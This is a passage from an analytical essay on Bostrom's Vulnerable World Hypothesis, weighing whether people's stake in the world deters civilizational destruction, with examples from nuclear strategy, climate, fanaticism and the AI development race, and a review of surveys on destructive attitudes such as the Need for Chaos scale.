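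Bostrom's and Sotos's similar numbers can lead to very different outcomes, depending on whether the dangerous people stay the same. Bostrom's one in a million is a share of the population, while Sotos's is each capable actor's chance of becoming willing in any given year. Suppose that one capable person in a million is always willing and would act at once, and that the rest never would. Among 180,000 capable people, there is a 16 percent chance that at least one is willing. If none is, civilization is safe for as long as the group stays the same, so its chance of lasting fifty years is 84 percent. That chance falls to about 41 percent if new people replace the whole group every ten years, and to about one in 8,000 in Sotos's model.

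### Would fewer dangerous people help?

If a policy cut the residual in half, P in Sotos's model would also halve. The yearly risk in the main example would drop from 16 percent to just under 9, and the median would double to 7.7 years. Bostrom thinks the same change would remove only about 5 or 10 percent of the total risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities.

Bostrom reasons that nobody knows how destructive the technology will be, and therefore how many willing users would be enough to devastate civilization. Halving the residual helps only if that number lies between the residual's new size and its old one. He spreads his uncertainty evenly over orders of magnitude, so he thinks the number is about as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. On this scale, a factor of two covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude. If the plausible range is three orders wide, halving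 the residual prevents disaster in 0.3/3, or 10 percent, of cases. If the range is six orders wide, it does so in 5 percent.

For example, suppose 8,000 people are willing to use a technology that lets each of them kill a million. Reaching Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths would take 1,200 of them, or 12 if each could kill 100 million. Even if only 4,000 people were willing, there would be more than enough attackers in either case.

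Sotos's figure is for one year, while Bostrom asks whether disaster ever happens, and over a long period the two largely agree. Where the risk is high, a smaller residual mostly delays disaster. In Sotos's main example, the chance of disaster within fifty years is 99.99 percent, and halving P lowers it only to 98.9 percent. If the danger is much smaller, with 10,000 capable actors and a P of one in 10 million, halving P cuts the fifty-year risk from 4.9 percent to 2.5 percent.

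Bostrom makes an exception for the early years of a technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Screening a small group of applicants is much easier than changing human nature. The United States has checked people who work with dangerous germs more closely since the anthrax letters of 2001. But someone who fails the checks can look for a country with looser rules, and the checks still mainly control access to samples, even though information and technology are increasingly important.

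Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, is more hopeful about changing people. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects to treating the residual as a fixed list of names. Its members change, so we should ask which experiences turn someone into a member. He thinks living under totalitarianism is an important one, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a brilliant astrophysics graduate in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After seeing Red Guards beat her father to death, she comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes to resist totalitarian movements and to deradicalize the people they have damaged. He accepts that this won't reduce the residual to zero, but thinks it would give us more time, and that even Type-1 dangers probably require some minimum number of people.

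A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real mass murderers, and this one doesn't fully support the theory, since Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who has embraced radical environmentalism. Ćirković's idea does fit the dependence argument, though. Ye has a career and a husband, and she murders her husband to keep her secret. Her suffering made her want the destruction more, so giving her more to lose would probably not have stopped her.

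Ćirković's warning about surveillance is more convincing. Bostrom describes extremely effective policing as the general protection against Type-1 dangers, and he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. Ćirković fears that steps in this direction would radicalize more people, whose existence would justify more surveillance. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If locking up each hundred produced even one person who wanted revenge on the world, the policy would replace every plotter it removed.

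### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that many people in technology claim they are, citing everything from guns to germs to hacking, but that he hasn't seen anyone produce data showing such a trend over time. He quotes Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons have been through history. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

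This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the danger has been growing steadily. It counts for less against Bostrom, who doesn't claim this and whose black ball would bring a sudden jump in danger. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy did have experience with explosives, but it didn't apply to nuclear fission.

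Nielsen also argues that an easy way to destroy the world could exist even though nothing has destroyed it by accident. Random natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, even over billions of years, while people who understand a subject can search in the right place. He calls the rival view, that we are extremely unlikely ever to find such a method, the "Friendly World Hypothesis." We can't tell from physics alone which view is right, because the danger also depends on accidents of history, such as which germs our immune systems already recognize.

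The trouble with this defence is that even a long quiet record is little evidence against a jump that hasn't happened yet. Hanson worries about reasoning from extreme cases for a similar reason, and repeats the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law". Some unlikely disasters can seem to justify a powerful world government, but others, such as a permanent tyranny, can seem to rule one out. He complains that Bostrom says almost nothing about these downsides. Bostrom replies in the paper that they are already well known and that he offers no verdict on the overall balance. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defended him in a similar way against *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, but added that he should have been clearer because so many readers think he is recommending surveillance. The danger could still be real even if the remedy would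 be terrible.

Ćirković objects instead that the urn makes invention look like pure luck. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so he would map the possibilities in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly agrees, suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, but he warns that studying a danger can spread it. The little that Ted Taylor told John McPhee about his simple bomb was enough, according to Nielsen, for the physicist Peter Zimmerman to work out the design.

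## The case that people who depend on the world still help to damage it

Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" consists of very unusual people, the few who would misuse an easily made weapon in a Type-1 vulnerability. He thinks people with ordinary motives, such as money, convenience and fear, could also devastate civilization. Global warming, for example, is a problem because driving appeals to nearly everybody. Bostrom points out that it wouldn't be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive cars chose to.

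People with a lot to lose may still do damage because they keep the gain while everyone shares the harm, because they think waiting is more dangerous than attacking, because they don't know about the danger, or because the world they are damaging is somebody else's.

### Small harms that add up

In what Bostrom calls a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage devastates civilization. He illustrates it with a worse version of global warming. Typical forecasts put warming at 3 to 4.5 degrees Celsius by 2100 if there is no significant action on emissions. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, people driving to work and heating their homes might have caused a rise of 15 or 20 degrees.

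Bostrom's simplest example is an imaginary action that almost anyone can take in private. It saves each person who takes it a share X of their annual income, but if half the world's population takes it, civilization is devastated. Hardly anyone would take it if X were zero, but more people would as X rose. He thinks a small X, "perhaps less than 1 per cent", would be enough for half of humanity to take it.

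Suppose someone earns $30,000 a year, so that 1 percent is $300, and the end of civilization would be as bad for this person as losing $10 million. The person's choice matters only if it brings the total to exactly half the world, or 4 billion people. If the number of others who take the action is equally likely to be anything between 3 and 5 billion, the chance that this person's choice decides the outcome is one in 2 billion. The expected personal loss is therefore $10 million divided by 2 billion, or half a cent. A purely selfish person would take the action to save a dollar, and would then lose everything if enough other people did the same.

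If this person cared about everyone else's losses as much as their own, the expected harm would be 8 billion times as large, or $40 million, and saving $300 could not justify it. Their own stake is worth half a cent in this calculation, so if people would hold out for anything close to 1 percent, conscience must be the reason.

The 1 percent figure is a guess, which Bostrom supports by noting how little most people give to global charity. He thinks this is consistent with a figure well below 1 percent, but admits that people might sacrifice much more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good. I think this seriously weakens the guess, because plenty of people who give nothing to charity would refuse $300 to help poison a reservoir. But if the guess is roughly right, making people kinder would help only a little. Doubling the figure to 2 percent would prevent disaster only where the harmful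 action saves people between 1 and 2 percent of their income.

People do sometimes look after things they share. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in economics largely for studying how they manage it. One of her best-known cases is a Swiss village whose farmers have shared mountain pastures for centuries without ruining them. The farmers could see how many cows their neighbours sent up the mountain and could fine anyone who sent too many, but eight billion strangers acting in private can't monitor or fine each other in this way.

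The Montreal Protocol is a closer match in scale. Under this treaty, countries phased out CFCs, industrial gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments restricted the manufacturers, who found substitutes, rather than relying on billions of shoppers to give up their refrigerators, so the cost to each person was small. Bostrom mentions that CFCs are also very potent greenhouse gases, and imagines a world where industry needed far more of them and the effects on the climate took a long time to appear. Countries would have found it much harder to agree on the treaty in that world.

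These cases suggest that having something to lose does more to prevent damage through politics than through private choices. The person who would pocket the $300 could still sensibly vote for a law that forbids everyone to take the action, since the law would cost them $300 and remove the whole danger. But enough countries have to pass such a law. Bostrom wrote in 2019 that efforts to curb emissions had so far achieved little globally.

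### When striking first looks safer

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, can each devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, nobody could detect a missile launch, and one nuclear explosion could destroy other nuclear weapons from farther away than it actually can. The side that struck first would then have destroyed the other and survived fairly well itself.

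Suppose a country has 100 units to lose. If it strikes first, it loses 10 of them to fallout and ruined trade, and if the enemy strikes first, it loses all 100. Waiting then has a higher expected loss than attacking once the country's leaders believe the chance of an enemy strike is above 10 percent. The enemy's leaders can do the same calculation, which gives each side another reason to fear the other.

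Giving the country more to lose doesn't help. If its wealth and both losses double, the threshold for attacking first stays at 10 percent. If all the new wealth would survive a first strike but not an enemy attack, the threshold falls to 5 percent, so the richer country has more reason to attack. A secure means of retaliation does help, because an attacker would then lose 100 too and gain nothing by going first. The dependence argument therefore works between nuclear powers only while their weapons ensure that an attacker would lose what it has.

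Estimates of how dangerous the Cold War was differ widely. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than a 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war, and reports that President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. John Mueller, whose list of failed predictions Pinker uses, thinks the probability was always very low.

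Bostrom also quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. If that is true, the United States may have been close to being able to strike first safely, but it didn't attack. My calculation leaves out trust and any reluctance to kill millions of people. Bostrom says the scenario would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Because so few states are involved, he thinks a change of attitude in even a few of them could help a lot.

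### Dangers that nobody knows about

Depending on the world can't deter people from damaging it if they don't foresee the damage. Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk, whose discovery by default leads people to devastate civilization by accident. Nobody involved has to be malicious or in a hurry. Even if everyone cooperated perfectly, they would wrongly decide that the benefits outweighed the harms.

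In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, realized that the explosion might be hot enough to start a nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. That would have killed everyone. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it wouldn't happen. The first test, in 1945, confirmed the calculations.

In 1954, American scientists miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They expected 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would react. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

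Oppenheimer's reaction shows how a stake in the world can still be useful, since people who live on a planet have a good reason to check whether they are about to burn it. But their check can be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a one in 100 chance of disaster if it does. The real risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the analysis's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

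Bostrom then supposes that the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The Americans would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead out of worry that Hitler wouldn't stop for a 1 percent risk. They would then have knowingly accepted the danger because of a rival, which makes this a Type-2a vulnerability.

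They might also have been wrong about the rival. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg seems to have discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, which may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb. Two sides that both fear destroying the world could still race to do something that might destroy it, because neither believes the other is afraid.

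### When the harm falls on other people

In all these cases, the people who do the damage would also suffer from it. In many other cases they wouldn't, and only their feelings about the victims hold them back. Political scientists have tested how strong those feelings are when the victims live in an enemy country.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a July 2015 experiment in which a representative sample of Americans read an invented news story based on the choice President Truman faced in 1945. Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can order a march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. Some people read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, some about a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, and some about a conventional attack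 that would kill 100,000.

In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later debate about the study, Sagan and Valentino report that 56 percent preferred the smaller nuclear strike to the ground war, and 67 percent preferred the conventional attack. Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) quotes Sagan's most shocking figure, that 60 percent would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians. Those who approved would not necessarily have chosen that strike themselves. Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017) explains that people preferred the ground war to the strike that would kill 2 million, but that at least 59 percent would have supported a president who ordered any of the strikes, even if they had preferred something else.

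Some of the support came from a wish for revenge. In another version, people could choose a peace deal that let Iran's supreme leader remain as a spiritual figure without political power. About 41 percent chose the deal, but 40 percent still preferred the nuclear strike, even though the deal would also have saved the soldiers.

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Stopping Power of Norms*. They repeated the question about a conventional attack with 2,500 Americans, and describe the results in OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*. When people had to choose between the ground war and the strike, 57 percent leaned towards the strike, compared with 67 percent in the original study. Support fell to 46 percent when people first had to say whether it is wrong to attack civilians deliberately. Another group could write whatever they would do as president,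 and only 34 percent chose the strike. Nearly half rejected both options, and many of them suggested negotiating or withdrawing.

This is a good objection to the claim that most Americans would willingly bomb a city, though 34 percent is still a large share of the country. The objection is less reassuring about a real crisis, because a president may also give the public two bad options and say there are no others.

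For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024, using the same Iranian story but changing the number of soldiers at risk. When the story didn't mention any American deaths, 14 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with 50 percent when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. More than 20 percent were willing to use a nuclear weapon to save 100 soldiers.

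Overall, about 70 percent of the choices were for the ground war, so support was lower than in 2015. The drop may be because the participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, so it isn't firm evidence that Americans have changed their minds.

The researchers also found that a worse option can make a terrible one look acceptable. Among people who had first considered only the strike that would kill 2 million, 28 percent wanted a nuclear attack. When the researchers added a třird option, a strike that would kill 100,000, the share who wanted either nuclear attack rose to 40 percent. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

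The respondents risked nothing by answering, and the Iran in the story had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Two million deaths is only one six-hundredth of Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. The surveys are therefore very weak evidence about whether people would wreck the world they live in. They are better evidence about another safeguard, people's horror at mass killing, which seems to weaken quickly when killing enemies would save people on their own side.

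That horror may also depend on who started the war. In a later survey by Sagan's team about an unprovoked strike on North Korea, 77 percent of Americans opposed killing civilians, according to Carpenter's *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong* (Duck of Minerva, 2019). Americans were also wary of real fighting with Iran. In AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran*, most people thought the action had gone too far, and 62 percent opposed sending ground troops.

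### People who expected a better world

Many of the people who organized history's worst massacres thought they were about to inherit a better world, such as a perfect communist society, a Thousand-Year Reich or a religious paradise. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and the mass killings under Stalin, Hitler and Mao. It defines a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain of being right, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and is willing to use any means.

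A fanatic who expects paradise after the killing thinks he would lose the future by not killing, whereas the dependence argument's comparison, W > V + c, treats the future as something an attacker would lose by attacking. The more the fanatic cares about his children's lives in the new society, the more reason he has to kill whoever stands in its way.

The same essay counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million altogether. The ten worst account for 68 percent of those deaths. The essay blames eight of the ten mainly on fanaticism. It attributes the other two, King Leopold's rule in the Congo and the First World War, to greed and to competition between states, respectively. The people responsible for those two didn't want the world to end either.

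*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* acknowledges that its classification depends on many judgment calls. It leaves out accidental famines, and it omits the Atlantic slave trade because most of those deaths came before 1800. A reader who commented on the essay objected that confident, respectable worldviews can be just as dangerous, and cited the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which Western powers encouraged and which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people. If the objection is right, fanaticism is too narrow an explanation. The objection would also further weaken the dependence argument, because it adds more people who killed while expecting life to go on.

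Not all the killers believed in the cause. Some followers of fanatical movements only conform to the group, and others are opportunists. When a regime controls jobs, homes and the police, people who depend on those things have a selfish reason to obey it. Dependence can then lead an ordinary official to take part in a massacre that someone with nothing to lose might have refused to join.

The essay estimates that between 500 million and 1 billion people alive today hold fanatical views, far more than Bostrom's 8,000. I wouldn't rely on this number, because it comes mostly from surveys about support for ideological violence and religious punishments, and agreeing with a harsh statement is very different from joining a massacre.

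Fanatical leaders, like separatists, need a world to rule, and even the Second World War fell far short of Bostrom's threshold. Both facts offer some comfort, but the leaders who fought that war did not have today's weapons for most of it, and a leader who expects his own side to survive might accept many more deaths.

### The race to build AI

The companies building the most advanced AI are a current example, because some of their leaders have said that it could kill everyone, including them. Sam Altman wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization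 at 10 to 25 percent.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, which collects these statements, is part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The piece begins with incentives. An OpenAI researcher may think that if they quit, OpenAI will carry on without them, and that if OpenAI closed, Google would build the same thing. The job pays hundreds of thousands of dollars a year or more. If this researcher values survival at $10 million and thinks that quitting would cut the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, that reduction is worth $100 to them.

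This is like the $300 example, but with a much larger reward. For the companies, the AI race looks more like a first strike. Bostrom lists the race as a possible Type-2a vulnerability, in which the leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to a more reckless developer.

In 2025 Elon Musk, who had once warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, admitted to "dragging my feet" for years before deciding that AI would happen anyway and that it was better to be a participant than a spectator. Bostrom answers the argument that somebody else will do it by saying that each developer has at least some effect on when a technology arrives, and that one who had no effect would be wasting their time. This is a good reply to a scientist who wants to change the world, but it doesn't apply to an engineer who mainly wants the salary.

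The incentive explanation seems to me to fit junior engineers better than chief executives, whose decisions can change the odds by much more than one in 100,000. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it is overdone, and they put more weight on ordinary self-deception. Inventors have often misjudged dangers to themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. New companies also attract optimists. The people most convinced in 2015 that superintelligence would be lethal did not start AI companies, so the founders were mostly people who had persuaded themselves it would be fine.

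They also think the field has got used to risks that would horrify other engineers. Bridge designers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, and even the lower end of Amodei's range is 10,000 times as high. Finally, they suspect that some developers don't believe their own warnings fully enough to imagine their friends and children dead.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these explanations are guesses about other people's minds. Developers give other reasons. Many now say that if they stop, China will get there first, although Yudkowsky and Soares object that OpenAI's founders didn't say this at the beginning. A few have said it might be acceptable for machines to replace us. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, and someone who shares Page's view may not count human extinction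 as the loss of everything they value.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. Better evidence of danger should restrain developers who are too optimistic, since they want to live. It would do much less to restrain those who already accept the danger and fear a rival. They need some assurance that the rival will stop too.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers make their living from the technology, so the letter is evidence that people inside the AI race will use their position to try to slow it down. It is also what we should expect from people who would gain little by stopping alone but a great deal if everyone slowed down together. But signing a letter is a much smaller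 sacrifice than resigning, and this one did not commit anyone to stop work while they waited for the government.

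## How many people want mass destruction

Surveys of destructive attitudes produce much higher figures than Bostrom's guess of one in a million. Psychologists and pollsters have asked many thousands of people about burning society down, hurting others and human extinction, and often between 3 and 20 percent give alarming answers. If 3 percent of people worldwide answered this way, that would be 240 million people.

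Presumably very few people want the mass destruction Bostrom worries about. People may enjoy imagining a disaster, say they would like one to happen, intend to cause one, or try to. Surveys detect fantasies and stated wishes fairly well and intentions much less well, and they are almost useless for predicting who will act.

### The Need for Chaos

The best-known measure of destructive wishes is the Need for Chaos scale, which political scientists developed while studying why people spread hostile rumours online. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, describe the need as a wish to start afresh by destroying the established order. They tested eleven statements on 1,004 American adults and kept seven for the scale. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

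One statement is "I think society should be burned to the ground." Another is "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things." The one closest to mass destruction describes a fantasy in which a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. People who agree with it admit to having this fantasy, and may imagine themselves among the survivors, but their agreement doesn't show whether they would cause such a disaster.

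Most people reject all of this. When Petersen and colleagues converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1, the average was 0.17.

In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put the seven statements to 12,250 people, about 5,000 each in the United States and Britain and a little over 1,000 each in Canada and Australia. To avoid choosing an arbitrary cutoff score for chaos-seekers, they used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Four groups fitted the data well.

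| Country | High Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | Low Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% | 10% | 17% | 69% |
| Britain | 3% | 13% | 15% | 70% |
| Canada | 10% | 8% | 16% | 66% |
| Australia | 8% | 11% | 21% | 60% |

People in the High Chaos group average about 6 out of 7 on every statement, and they agree most strongly with the one about destroying beautiful things. Rebuilders average 1.3 on that statement and lean towards agreement with just two, that our institutions should burn and that we need to tear them down and start over.

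Together the two groups make up 15 to 19 percent of each country, but not all of them want society destroyed. When asked whether society should be burned to the ground, the Rebuilders average 3.9, just on the "disagree" side of neutral. In Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux said the Rebuilders want society to start over but don't want to hurt people. Excluding them leaves the High Chaos group, which makes up 3 to 10 percent of each country.

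More recent American data look similar. In February and March 2025, the University of Delaware's Center for Political Communication asked 1,600 Americans about four of the statements, including the ones about burning society and the natural disaster. Dannagal Young and Kevin Arceneaux report in Asia Times that fewer than 20 percent agreed with each. Scores were highest among people under 40, people with less education and people who paid the least attention to politics. High scorers trusted journalists, the federal government and people in general less than other respondents did, but trusted Donald Trump and Elon Musk more.

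### Feeling pushed aside

Petersen and colleagues think the need for chaos arises when people who crave status feel that society has shut them out. Someone who can't gain status in the existing order may prefer to destroy it and hope to rank higher afterward. In their American surveys, need for chaos scores were highest among people who both felt marginalized and said they would take risks to gain status. Feeling that they had personally lost status mattered more than feeling that their group had.

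Black men had the highest scores on average, which the researchers attributed to greater worry about their place in society. White men worried less, but those who felt their status was under threat reacted more strongly than any other group.

Feeling marginalized is different from being poor. Arceneaux and colleagues cite earlier research in which the need for chaos was more common among people with middle incomes than among those with low incomes. In surveys Arceneaux helped run during the 2024 American election, people who felt low in status and people who felt high in status both scored above average. He told Science News that the high-status people seemed worried about losing their advantage.

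If this theory is right, most chaos-seekers have a reason to stop well short of killing everyone, because status requires other people to look up to them. In this they would resemble the separatists who need a country to govern, though their plans are much vaguer. The theory fits the High Chaos group less well. Arceneaux and colleagues describe its members as nihilists who are only looking out for themselves, and found no consistent differences in age, sex or education between this group and the Rebuilders.

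The behaviour researchers have linked to the scale is also fairly mild. In the American surveys, people who scored one standard deviation higher were about 10 points more willing, on a 100-point scale, to share hostile political rumours. They shared rumours about both parties, partly to stir people up against politicians and to amuse their friends. High Chaos Americans rated their chance of joining an illegal protest almost 3 points higher, out of 10, than Low Chaos Americans did. In Britain the difference was about 1 point.

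### Doubts about the scale

All seven statements express a wish for chaos, so a person who agrees with every statement they are shown gets the same score as a nihilist. In the American sample, the High Chaos group was more likely than the Low Chaos group to agree that all further immigration should stop, and also more likely to agree that the death penalty is never justified. Some people do hold both views, but the result would also fit respondents who agree with whatever they are asked.

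Petersen and colleagues dealt with this by adding two statements in favour of order, which a real chaos-seeker should reject. The scores had much the same distribution as before, which they found reassuring. But in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, Bertrams and Krispenz (2026) found that among 817 German speakers, answers to the two new statements were only weakly related to answers to the original seven. People can dislike talk of order and clear rules without wanting destruction. If the new statements measure a different attitude, they can't show whether people meant their answers to the old ones.

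The German results also make the High Chaos group look less common. Three-quarters of the participants averaged below 2 out of 7 on the original statements, and nobody averaged above 5.29. If 3 percent had belonged to the High Chaos group, as in Britain, about 25 people would have averaged around 6. Bertrams and Krispenz removed eight people who failed an attention check or admitted they hadn't answered seriously, but even if all eight were top scorers, most of the 25 would still be missing. The participants were paid volunteers from an online platform and leaned slightly left, so they may be unusual. Still, the share of extreme scorers seems to depend heavily on whom researchers recruit.

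Careless answers probably inflate the Medium Chaos group as well. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), from SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, explains that inattentive people tend to score near the middle of a scale. Most people strongly reject chaos, so careless answers make the public look more destructive than it is. Arceneaux and colleagues noticed that people in the Medium Chaos group also chose the middle of other scales and that, in the United States and Britain, they tended to admit that they didn't take surveys seriously. The researchers mostly left this group out of their conclusions.

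The scale still measures something real. Bertrams and Krispenz found that high scorers were considerably more likely to justify political violence (a correlation of 0.48) and to say they would support or join illegal or violent action for their group. People's scores were fairly similar when they retook the test about three weeks later. The link with low social status, which is central to the theory, was weak, with a correlation of −0.10 that failed the statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance.

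### Wanting people to suffer

Moshagen and colleagues, psychologists who study malevolent personalities, use a 16-item questionnaire to measure the "dark factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly and to hold beliefs that justify it. Their largest public dataset covers more than 37,000 people in over thirty countries. Almost 17 percent agreed or strongly agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 percent said they would take a punch if it meant that someone they disliked received two. Roughly 12 percent denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

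The statement about hell is particularly relevant because it describes someone whose wish to do harm outweighs everything they have to lose. But "some people" could mean a violent former husband or a war criminal, and respondents can agree without facing any consequences. If 17 percent of people were really willing to ruin themselves to hurt someone, the world would be far more violent than it is.

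Estimates of how common personality disorders are vary just as much with the method. Sanz-García and colleagues combined 16 samples of adults, mostly from Western countries, and estimated that 4.5 percent had psychopathy. The figure was 1.2 percent when they used only studies based on a checklist that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. In an American survey of 43,093 adults, 6.2 percent had narcissistic personality disorder if only one of their symptoms had to cause problems in their lives. Requiring every symptom to cause problems reduced the figure to 1 percent, based on the same people's answers.

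A callous person usually has no wish to destroy the world, since even a swindler needs other people. In the comparison W > V + c, callousness raises W, the value a person puts on the destruction, from strongly negative to around zero. Someone who feels no horror at a billion deaths may still want to keep a house, a salary and an audience. The dependence argument describes such people best, because self-interest may be nearly all that restrains them. Even a modest stake in the world is enough to restrain them if they don't want to destroy it.

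The danger comes from people who combine callousness with a strong wish to do harm, and from people with a grievance so great that they stop caring who gets hurt. Using the same 16-item questionnaire, Bertrams and Krispenz found a correlation of 0.46 between the dark factor and the Need for Chaos, so the two tend to go together. But we can't estimate how many people are extreme on both from a correlation of that size among ordinary volunteers.

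### From a thought to an act

Research on shootings gives a better idea of how many people have violent thoughts but never carry out an attack. Hicks and Ilgen (2026), in *Prevalence of thoughts of shooting others among US adults*, surveyed 7,034 Americans in 2025. They found that 3.3 percent had seriously thought about shooting another person in the past year, which corresponds to more than 8.5 million adults. 7.3 percent had done so at some point in their lives, which corresponds to more than 19 million.

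Of the people who had ever had such thoughts, 8 percent had taken a gun to a particular place with a possible shooting in mind, according to *Thoughts don't kill people*, the University of Michigan's account of the study. That is about 0.6 percent of all adults, or about 1.5 million people. Only about 500 of those surveyed had ever had the thoughts, so the 8 percent is based on about 40 people and could easily be several points too high or too low. Brian Hicks, who led the study, says that most people with these thoughts never act on them, but so many people have them that the few who do act cause tens of thousands of deaths and injuries a year.

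Most people who have seriously thought about shooting someone had a particular person in mind, and a plague would not serve their purpose. When asked whom they had thought of shooting, 51 percent named an enemy, and others named relatives, partners or government officials. A quarter said someone they didn't know, which included both strangers they had quarrelled with and people in a public place. So fewer than 2 percent of adults have ever seriously thought about shooting a stranger, and only some of those were thinking of a crowd.

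The study also found that 21 percent of people with such thoughts had told somebody, so Kevin Kelly's argument that large plots tend to leak applies to some extent even to people acting alone.

Approval of political violence is also far more common than willingness to commit it. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,248 Americans for *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*. Almost 36 percent thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims, such as stopping police violence or preserving a way of life based on European traditions. Only 2 to 3 percent said they were strongly willing to use violence themselves, whether to support or to resist the government's enforcement of its policies.

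The two questions cover different causes, so the drop from 36 percent to 3 percent doesn't measure exactly how many people lose their nerve. The definition of violence was also broad and included any physical force that could cause pain. Even the 3.6 percent who firmly agreed in 2024 that the United States needed a civil war "to set things right" presumably expected their country to exist afterwards.

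### Asking about the end of humanity

Pollsters don't seem to have asked people directly whether they would end humanity if they could. The nearest question is whether human extinction would be bad, which Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Of these, 143 (78 percent) said yes and 40 said no. But people can think extinction would not be bad without wanting it to happen, let alone wanting to cause it. They may think that humanity has had its turn, or that nobody would be left to mind. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer to whether we need to prevent extinction was 6.

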